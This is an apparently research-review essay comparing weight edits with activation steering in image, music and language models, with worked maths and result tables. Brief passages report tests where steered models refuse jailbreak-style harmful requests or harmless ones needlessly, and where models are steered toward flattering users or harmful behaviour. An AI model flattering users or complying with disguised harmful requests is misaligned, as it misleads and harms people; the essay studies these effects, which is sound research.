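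Their method, KANSteer, learns a curve γ through the stages, along with an encoder e that estimates where on the curve an activation lies. To steer by an amount α, the program adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

to the activation x. If the curve is a straight line, this is the same vector everywhere, as in ordinary steering. Take instead the curve γ(z) = (z, z²). Moving from z = 0 to z = 1 adds (1, 1), but moving from z = 1 to z = 2 adds (1, 3), so the vector depends on how far along the concept the picture already is. A straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 4) would pass through (1, 2) and miss the curve's own middle point, (1, 1).

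"KAN" stands for Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which is built from adjustable one-variable functions. Here each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation has its own smooth function of z. Butt and colleagues fitted the curves on FLUX.1 schnell with one step, then reused them with four steps and on FLUX.1 dev. The table compares these curves with straight-line steering, averaged over the concepts. The directional score measures how well the change in the picture matches the intended change in the text. FID is the distance from pictures generated by prompting for each stage.

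| FLUX.1 version | Path | Directional score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Variance in activation changes left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| schnell, 1 step | line | 0.108 | 47.9 | 62% |
| | curve | 0.170 | 28.6 | 47% |
| schnell, 4 steps | line | 0.086 | 38.2 | 49% |
| | curve | 0.149 | 28.3 | 45% |
| dev | line | 0.053 | 46.7 | 54% |
| | curve | 0.110 | 33.8 | 48% |

In the example pictures, steering along a straight line leaves hair straight for a while and then suddenly makes it curly, whereas steering along the curve makes it wavy first. The curve also did better when the researchers fitted both methods to only the first three stages and steered on to the remaining two. It did worse on some concepts. For an oak tree in autumn, the curve had a directional score of only 0.098, compared with 0.155 for the line, and it changed more of the picture.

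The learned curves bend only mildly, which weakens the comparison. Butt and colleagues found that a straight line would capture about 75 per cent of the variation in the curve for hair and 86 per cent for facial expression. Yet for hair, the changes in activation predicted by their baseline line had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the real changes, compared with 0.88 for the curve. Such a mild bend can hardly explain so large a gap, so KANSteer probably also found a better overall direction. One could test this by steering along the straight line that best fits each learned curve.

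The choice of concepts also matters. A chrysalis is a different object from both a caterpillar and a butterfly, so there is little reason to expect it halfway between them. Hair curliness is a fairer test because its stages plausibly differ in degree. These bends are in the activations, so they don't contradict the nearly flat structure that w2w uses in the weights.

### Weekdays and a car on a hill

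The clearest evidence that steering should follow a curve comes from models other than text-to-image generators. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven points, which form a loop with the days in order.

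They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in between, but on the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. This is because a straight path can pass near the middle of the curve, where no day is much closer than any other. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre.

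Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by the average distance between the model's answer probabilities and those it produces without intervention. A lower score means more natural output.

| Task | Straight path | Path along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards from a natural sequence of answers, searching for activations that would produce it without giving the search the curve's location. The activations it found followed the curve much more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. This shows that the curve is more than a convenient way of joining seven points.

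The visual test used Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small world model, a network that predicts the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. The activations for different car positions lie on a curve that almost closes, so two distant positions can have similar activations. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line instead produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to its destination.

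Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve of the model's "behaviour", while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06. The behaviour is a set of probabilities for the car's position, which the researchers calculated from the distances between the same activations and the average activation for each position. The two curves were therefore almost bound to agree, so the generated frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation.

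These results don't automatically carry over to text-to-image generators. Weekdays have a known order and the answer is a single word, but concepts like "chubby" or "Monet-like" have no agreed sequence of stages to fit a curve through. A diffusion model also has different activations at each denoising step, so a curve fitted at one step may be wrong at the next. KANSteer, the closest equivalent for image generators, transferred between versions of FLUX.1 but left almost half of the variation in the activation changes unexplained.

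### When is a straight line good enough?

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. On the curve (z, z²), the direction at z = 1 is the vector (1, 2). Adding 0.1 times that vector ends 0.01 below the curve, and adding the whole vector ends 1 below it, so a step ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large. Butt and colleagues found that the learned curves are also straighter over shorter intervals. A fixed vector can therefore work well for a slight change in age or expression but fail for a change from one extreme to the other.

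An earlier method, LOCO Edit, relies on this local straightness. It comes from *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and changes the noisy image partway through denoising instead of an internal layer. At each step, a diffusion model in effect predicts the finished picture f(x) from the noisy image x. For a small change λv,

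f(x + λv) ≈ f(x) + λJv

where J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each number in the prediction changes with each number in the noisy image. Chen and colleagues found that this approximation holds well over a range of noise levels, and that J has low rank there. Most small changes to the noisy image then have almost no effect on the predicted picture, while a few directions have a large one.

A singular value decomposition of J finds those few directions, so the method needs no labels or training. To edit only the mouth, for example, LOCO Edit finds directions that change the mouth and removes the part of each that would alter the rest of the face. Directions found in one picture often work in others. However, a low-rank J describes only the neighbourhood of one noisy image, so it reveals little about the overall shape of a concept. The surface of a sphere, for example, is curved even though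 a small patch around any point is nearly flat and two-dimensional.

How smoothly steering works also depends on whether the model has memorised the picture. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of a small two-layer denoising network. When the network memorises, its weights store individual training images, and a few internal units respond very strongly to each one. If it generalises instead, the weights capture patterns common to many images, and the response is spread more evenly over many units. Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in full-sized image generators, where steering changed newly composed pictures smoothly but gave much less control over memorised ones. This is probably because a small push can't outweigh the few dominant units, and a push strong enough to do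 so replaces the stored picture. Tests of steering should therefore report results for memorised pictures separately, since averaging them with the rest could make a smooth method look erratic.

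## Is it better to steer by weights or by activations?

Some weight edits and some kinds of activation steering are the same operation. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias:

y = Wx + b

Activation steering adds αv to this layer's y in every run. Saving b + αv in place of b produces the same output as activation steering for any given input, so the model generates the same images. The choice between the two methods is therefore only a matter of convenience.

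Most published weight-steering and activation-steering methods also differ in other ways. One may respond to the input while the other doesn't, or they may act on different layers or at different denoising steps. A comparison can therefore show that one method works better without showing that it does so because it steers by weights or by activations.

### When the two are the same

Steering can also remove a direction v of length 1 from a layer's output. The dot product vᵀy measures how far y lies along v, and the program subtracts that much of v:

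y − v(vᵀy) = (I − vvᵀ)y = (I − vvᵀ)Wx + (I − vvᵀ)b

Replacing W with (I − vvᵀ)W and b with (I − vvᵀ)b, where I is the identity matrix, has exactly the same effect as removing the component along v from the layer's output. For example, if v is (0, 1), both methods turn the output (3, 4) into (3, 0).

The same works for any intervention that replaces y with My + c, where M is a matrix and c is a vector. The new weights are MW and the new bias is Mb + c. But M and c have to be the same for every prompt, position and denoising step, because the layer uses the same weights for all of them. SHIFT, the method that removed Snoopy, doesn't meet this condition, because its vectors differ between prompt positions and their strength depends on the prompt. KANSteer doesn't either, because its vector depends on the current activation.

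A layer also needs a bias to store the vector. The query, key and value layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have no biases, so one would have to add them and adapt the software that loads the model.

### When a weight edit responds to the input

Suppose W is the identity matrix, u is (0, 1), a is (1, 0), and an edit adds ΔW = 0.5uaᵀ to W. For an input x, the edited layer outputs x + 0.5(a · x)u, which is x with half of its first number added to its second. The table compares this edit with adding the fixed vector (0, 1) to the activations.

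| Input | Output after the weight edit | Output after adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |

The two methods give the same result only for the first input. The fixed vector moves every input by the same amount, while the weight edit has a stronger effect on (4, 0) and none on (0, 2).

A rank-1 LoRA adapter has the same form as this ΔW. It is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Conversely, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats an activation update as a restricted rank-1 LoRA update. An activation update fits this form if every input includes an extra number that always equals 1. When a picks out only that number, a · x is always 1, and the adapter adds the same vector every time.

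A w2w edit changes both B and A in a rank-1 adapter, so it steers along two directions, the edit's change to B and B itself, which comes from the person's adapter. How far the output moves along each depends on the input x. In the value matrix of cross-attention, x is a prompt vector, which stays the same throughout a run. For one prompt, editing that matrix therefore has the same effect as adding a fixed vector to each word's value. A different prompt would need different vectors, which the edited weights produce automatically. In self-attention, x comes from the unfinished picture, so the shift also changes with position and step.

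Responding to the input may not always help. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compares fixed steering vectors with a LoRA adapter, whose effect depends on the input. Both have the same number of trained values (288,768 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 466,944 for FLUX.1 dev), and both aim to reproduce the gains from training a generator with rewards, for example for pictures that people would prefer or for legible text. In all five comparisons on image models, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between them included zero, though either could still have a small advantage. Rewards like these also suit fixed vectors, since one vector can improve the general look of almost any picture in a similar way. Responding to the input may matter more for an edit that adds a beard, which should change one person's face and leave a dog or a wall alone.

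### From a steering vector to edited weights

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of a language model to edit. They calculate the vector as a difference of average activations, then edit individual attention heads and neurons, each of which has its own matrix W. With v scaled to length 1, the change is

ΔW = λvkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

The edit is strongest for inputs that already make the component write a lot along v. Substituting k into the formula shows why:

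W + ΔW = (I + cvvᵀ)W, where c = λ / ‖Wᵀv‖

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output along v by 1 + c and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting c to −1 gives the formula for removing a direction. A positive c strengthens the part along v but can't create one where there is none. For example, if v is (0, 1), an output of (3, 0) has no part along v, so it stays (3, 0) for any c.

The number λ determines how much to edit each component. Sun and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity g between v and the component's average output. They then set

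λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρκ, 0) / [ρ(1 − κ)]

where ρ limits the overall size of the edits and κ controls how many components to leave unchanged. With ρ = 0.4 and κ = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.5 gets −1.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

One test measured how often the language model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. ITI and AUSteer are activation methods that also select particular heads or units. The table shows a compromise setting for each, and the AUSteer setting that produced the most refusals.

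| Method | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, compromise | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, compromise | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, most refusals | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit has the best combination of the two scores, although it still lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. It also refused more harmful prompts at a similar rate of needless refusals. At one strength, ordinary steering made the model refuse 60.5 per cent of harmful prompts and 65.8 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking ones. With Steer2Edit, the model refused 88.1 per cent of the harmful prompts and 66.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

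These results don't show that weights are a better place to intervene. Multiplying each component's output along v by the same 1 + c during every run would produce the same text as editing the weights. The advantage must come from which components the method changes and how it changes them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each method in the table selects its own components, so the test doesn't isolate the form of the intervention.

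Their tests cover language models, a vision-language model scored only on text, and DREAM-7B, which writes text by denoising, but no model that generates images. DREAM-7B is the closest to an image generator because activation steering acts again at every denoising step and its effects accumulate. Edited weights also act at every step, so their effects can accumulate too. Activation steering worked on DREAM-7B only at strengths of about 0.18 to 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 for ordinary language models. The setting that raised refusals most, from 51.5 to 79.5 per cent, cut accuracy on ordinary tasks from 33.8 to 1.3 per cent. Steer2Edit reached 88 per cent refusals with 18.8 per cent accuracy on those tasks, although accuracy in mathematics fell from 15.2 to 0.6 per cent.

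### How flexible can steering be and still fit into the weights?

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, answer this question for methods that steer by increasing a concept score. They train a quadratic function to recognise a concept from an activation x:

f(x) = xᵀPx + wᵀx + d

P is a symmetric matrix, w is a vector and d is a number. The score rises fastest in the direction 2Px + w, so the program replaces x with

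x + α(2Px + w) = (I + 2αP)x + αw

The direction depends on x, but the result is still a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. If x is the output of a layer with weights W and bias b, one can save

W_new = (I + 2αP)W and b_new = (I + 2αP)b + αw

and run the model without any steering code. Removing a direction v is the special case f(x) = −½(vᵀx)² with α = 1.

Zhu and Khalili also prove the converse. If such a step always gives a matrix times x plus a fixed vector, f must be a polynomial of degree two or less, because its slope changes at a constant rate. More complicated scores need a calculation during each run.

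Where the steering is applied also matters. In a transformer, each block adds its update to a running total called the residual stream. Changing the bias of the block's last layer can add a fixed vector to this total. Multiplying the total by I + 2αP is harder to do by editing weights, because the part carried over from earlier blocks doesn't pass through a weight matrix. Zhu and Khalili say that this kind of steering generally has to happen while the model runs.

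WAQS was tested on language models only. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored Llama-2-7B by multiplying the share of its answers that were truthful by the share that were informative. The model scored 20.4 per cent with WAQS and between 13.3 and 19.3 per cent with four other steering methods. Replacing the input-dependent direction with its average over the training data lowered the score to 13.5 per cent, so the advantage of WAQS depended on responding to the input. WAQS also disturbed ordinary writing more than steering with a linear score did. The error in predicting the next word of unrelated text was 2.41 with WAQS and 2.13 with the linear score.

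### Concept Sliders against steering in music

Staniszewski and colleagues directly compared weight edits, activation steering and other methods, but for music. They used the text-to-music generator Ace-Step to make 100 thirty-second tracks and steered them towards or away from nine concepts, such as piano, female vocals and a faster tempo. They tried 15 strengths in each direction and limited every method to the same maximum change in the sound.

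Their main score measures how much of the concept a method adds for a given amount of change to the track. They used two audio networks, MuQ and CLAP, to measure how well each track matched the concept. The table shows eight of the ten variants, and higher scores are better.

| Method | What it changes | Score with MuQ | Score with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | activations | 0.118 | 0.070 |
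| Difference of averages, two layers | activations | 0.104 | 0.065 |
| Concept Sliders | weights | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Switching prompts partway through | prompt | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| FreeSliders | noise predictions | 0.079 | 0.049 |
| Difference of averages, all layers | activations | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Steering selected prompt words | prompt vectors | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Steering the whole prompt | prompt vectors | 0.014 | 0.011 |

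Activation steering clearly beats Concept Sliders only when it targets the right layers, and only on the MuQ measure. The sparse autoencoder's lead on CLAP is 0.003, well within the reported margins of more than 0.01. Steering every layer with a difference of average activations does worse than Concept Sliders on both measures.

To find the layers that most influence a concept, Staniszewski and colleagues generated a track from a prompt such as "male voice" and saved the keys and values at one cross-attention layer. They then inserted these into a run prompted with "female voice" and checked whether a male voice appeared. In Ace-Step, two of the 24 layers had most of the influence over all the concepts tested. Limiting the difference-of-averages method to those layers improved its score by about 40 per cent, but limiting Concept Sliders to them made the results 21 to 25 per cent worse. Staniszewski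 and colleagues suggest that sliders add new mechanisms to the model, whereas steering uses existing ones. A simpler possibility is that a slider needs to change weights in more than two layers to learn a concept well.

Listeners in a 32-person study also favoured the activation methods, especially when they targeted the two layers. The study left out Concept Sliders, so it doesn't show whether people prefer steering to weight edits. Another test combined two or three concepts. Steering the two layers gave the best result for each of the nine combinations, but this test didn't include a slider for comparison either.

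The advantage may also be harder to reproduce in image generators. Staniszewski and colleagues report that earlier studies found that different kinds of visual concepts mostly depend on different layers, so one might have to search for the right layers separately for each kind.

### LoRA against an activation control for painting styles

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, make the case for activations in image generators. They leave Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights as they are and train a small network that turns the prompt into 16 numbers. These numbers set a scale γ and a shift β for each steered block, and the program adds

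s · f(t) · (γ ⊙ h + β)

to the activations, where h is the block's normalised features. The user sets the strength s. The function f(t) keeps the effect weak in the early denoising steps and lets it grow later. Both γ and β depend on the prompt, so this is more flexible than adding a fixed vector.

Wu and Summa trained this control and a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the same Art Nouveau pictures for the same number of steps. The control had 0.88 million trained parameters and the adapter had 0.80 million. They then compared how far each method moved the pictures towards the style, using settings at which both methods' pictures stayed about equally similar to the unedited ones, as measured by CLIP.

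| Similarity to unedited pictures, steering | Similarity to unedited pictures, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA | Reported advantage of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

The 80 per cent figure for steering's advantage is too high, because steering changed the pictures more than LoRA did in that row. Interpolating between steering's last two results gives an advantage of about 67 per cent at a similarity of 0.877.

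Steering was also more predictable than LoRA. As steering strength increased, the style shift rose steadily in all four painting styles tested. With LoRA, similarity to the original dropped sharply between 0.75 and 1 times the adapter's normal strength, and at 1.5 times the style shift no longer rose steadily.

Two of the three reasons Wu and Summa give for their method's advantage could also apply to adapters. One is that its effect grows in the later steps, and they found that removing this timing made steering less reliable at high strengths. An adapter can also start late, as Concept Sliders do, so a test of weights against activations should give both methods the same timing. The other is that all the steered blocks share the same 16 numbers, whereas LoRA learns a separate change for each matrix. But one could also build a set of adapters controlled by a few shared numbers.

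The remaining reason has more to do with the weights themselves. Wu and Summa argue that changing weights alters the rules that guide denoising, while changing activations only nudges the current state. This distinction is doubtful for a diffusion model, because the sampling program uses only the network's noise prediction, and both methods change that prediction for a given noisy image. If they produced the same predictions, they would lead to the same final image.

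A simpler method that steers along one fixed direction achieved only about 69 per cent of the style shift of Wu and Summa's control at equal similarity. Here too, the method that responds to its input did better. The study covers only artistic styles and has no human judges. Wu and Summa say that other targets, such as identity or fine attributes, would need their own tests.

### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

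In language models, there is evidence in favour of weights. Fierro and Roger developed contrastive weight steering, which starts with two fine-tuned copies of a model. They train one on answers that show a trait, such as flattering the user, and the other on answers that show its opposite. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the resulting weights, the steered model has weights

θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ is the model to be changed and k sets the strength. Subtraction cancels changes that both copies have in common, such as learning the format of the training answers. Concept Sliders use a similar contrast between noise predictions, but contrastive weight steering subtracts the weights themselves.

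Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with persona vectors, an activation method based on average differences. On questions about flattery unlike the training examples, weight steering usually worked better. It changed the content of the answers, while activation steering more often changed only their tone. When they steered models towards harmful behaviour, activation steering carried over less well to direct multiple-choice questions. It also caused more contradictions between a model's written reasoning and its final answer.

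Another test used a model fine-tuned to answer every school mathematics question. The aim was to make it refuse harmful requests written in the same form. Weight steering restored the refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions, but activation steering with the same data did not.

Fierro and Roger note that their tasks are simple, that they tried only one activation method, and that they checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also didn't try hard to optimise weight steering, so a more optimised version might work better. Their results are relevant to w2w because both methods add differences between fine-tuned models, but we don't know whether the advantage carries over to images. An image experiment would need to test the method on images unlike the training examples, for example by applying a beard direction learned from portraits to a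 person in a crowd.

### Can one steer the prompt instead?

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, get smooth control by changing the vectors that the text encoder produces from the prompt, without editing the generator's weights or internal activations. Gandelsman also helped develop w2w.

A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts for a concept such as age, like "a shot of a young person" and "a shot of an old person". Ekin and Gandelsman average the vectors for the words that differ, here "young" and "old", and subtract one average from the other to get a direction d. To edit a picture of a man, they add a multiple of d to the vector for "man". A language model chooses which words to change. The program then generates pictures with different multiples of d and searches for a range in which they change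 gradually and stay recognisable.

In a generator with cross-attention, this has a simple effect on the activations. If p is the vector for "man", its value becomes

W_V(p + αd) = W_V p + αW_V d

Changing the prompt vector for one word adds a fixed vector to that word's keys and values in every cross-attention layer. This method does not change the generator's own code, but in this kind of model it is equivalent to a form of activation steering. UCE instead leaves the prompt vectors unchanged and edits the matrices that process them.

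Ekin and Gandelsman compared several methods on FLUX.1 dev using 15 kinds of edit, including smiles, age, cartoon style and winter scenes. They used a model that answers questions about images to check whether each edit had worked. The unevenness score is low when the attribute changes in proportion to the rest of the picture.

| Method | What it changes | Edit success (higher is better) | Unevenness (lower is better) |
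|---|---|---|---|
| FluxSpace | activations | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| SAEdit | prompt vectors, using a trained sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Concept Slider for FLUX | weights | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Text-embedding steering | prompt vectors | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Text-embedding steering does about as well as a trained slider on both measures. The same table compares the slider, which edits weights, with FluxSpace, which steers activations, on the same image generator and concepts. The slider's edit success is more than twice that of FluxSpace. FluxSpace's edits are smoother and stay closer to the original picture, but Ekin and Gandelsman say this is largely because it often fails to make stronger changes. FluxSpace can't represent all activation methods, though, and the test didn't include SHIFT or KANSteer.

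The unevenness score also has a weakness, because it uses only the size of each change, not its sign. A slider that makes a person older, then younger, then older again could still score well.

Edit success depends heavily on which words' vectors are changed. When Ekin and Gandelsman changed only the first word's vector, edit success fell to 0.15. Changing every word's vector raised it to 0.44, but the average distance from the original picture rose from 0.20 to 0.34. This may partly explain why changing prompt vectors worked so badly in the music study, where one version changed the whole prompt. The other version changed only selected words and still scored worse than every method that didn't change prompt vectors, so the approach may suit Ace-Step less well.

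Steering the prompt also can't produce what the generator is unable to draw. The model still drew five fingers when the prompt specified six, so there was nothing to interpolate towards. A weight edit trained on pictures of six-fingered hands could in principle teach the model to draw them. A w2w adapter similarly adds a person the base model has never drawn.

### Keeping an edit, or switching it off

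A weight edit is easier to keep and share, because the saved weights run in ordinary software at normal speed. Activation steering needs a program that intervenes in every run, unless the steering can be written exactly into the weights. The added time can be small. For example, Wu and Summa's control raised the time for a calculation from 45.2 to 48.9 milliseconds, about 8 per cent.

Preparing an edit can take more work than applying it. A difference of average activations needs only pairs of prompts. A Concept Slider needs a training run, and w2w needed 65,000 training runs before it could find new directions with little computation. Text-embedding steering takes about 69 seconds to prepare a concept. It then needs another 29 seconds for each new prompt, mostly to generate the 14 or so pictures it uses to find suitable strengths.

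Activation steering doesn't always take less storage than weight steering, either. For one concept, SHIFT stores roughly 300 times as many numbers as a w2w face adapter. It would need only 58,368 numbers if it stored a single vector for each of the 19 blocks.

Activation steering is easy to undo, because the model returns to its original behaviour as soon as the program stops changing the activations. A separate LoRA adapter is just as easy to switch off, and if it has been merged into the weights, anyone who kept a copy can subtract it. But nobody can recover the original matrix from one that has had a direction removed. With v = (0, 1), for example, the outputs (3, 4) and (3, 7) both become (3, 0). This is useful for a company that wants to release a model without a certain concept, since users can't restore the old behaviour by deleting a few lines of steering code. They may still be able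 to get round the edit in other ways.

### One step, or one part of the picture

Activation steering can use a different vector at every denoising step. The closest equivalent with weights is to switch between models or adapter strengths partway through, as w2w and Concept Sliders can. This works well for a single switch, but changing an edit gradually over 30 steps would mean adjusting the adapter at every step.

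Activation steering has a clearer advantage when the change should affect only one region of the picture. A layer applies the same matrix at every position, so in a bedroom with two lamps, a weight edit that dims lamps will tend to dim both unless the features or the prompt distinguish them. Activation steering can add a vector only at the positions of the left lamp, though self-attention can still spread the change to other parts of the picture.

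Multiplying an adapter's output by a mask that is 1 over the left lamp and 0 elsewhere gives similar control. But the mask acts on activations while the model runs, so an edited weight file can't include it. Combining an adapter with a mask may be the most practical choice when an edit should be learned from many examples and confined to one object.

UCE's weight edits and SHIFT's steering both changed pictures of concepts they were meant to leave alone, but the tests used different generators, prompts and measures, so we can't tell from them which approach has fewer side effects. Because a weight edit's effect can depend on the input, it can leave unrelated content alone, though UCE's results show that it doesn't always do so. Activation methods can also respond to the input, either by using a calculation like Wu and Summa's or by steering only when a concept is present.

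### Has anyone compared w2w with activation steering?

No published study appears to compare w2w edits with activation steering on the same concepts. Dravid and colleagues compared w2w with prompting and Concept Sliders, and the studies above that include activation steering leave out w2w.

The 100 people whose adapters Dravid and colleagues held out would make a good test set. For each attribute, one could run adapters from the training set before and after a w2w edit and record the changes in activations. Averaging these changes at each layer and denoising step would give fixed steering vectors. One could then apply the vectors to the held-out people's unedited adapters and compare the pictures with those from the w2w edit, with both strengths set to make the attribute equally visible.

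If the fixed vectors preserved the people and backgrounds as well as the w2w edit did, the edit's ability to respond to each input would matter little, and one could use whichever method takes less compute or is more convenient. If w2w did better, the next step would be to let the steering vectors vary with the word or position, to find out how much flexibility activation steering needs to match the weight edit. The comparison should also include vectors made directly from pairs of prompts, since few people who want to steer a model will have 65,000 adapters to calculate them from.
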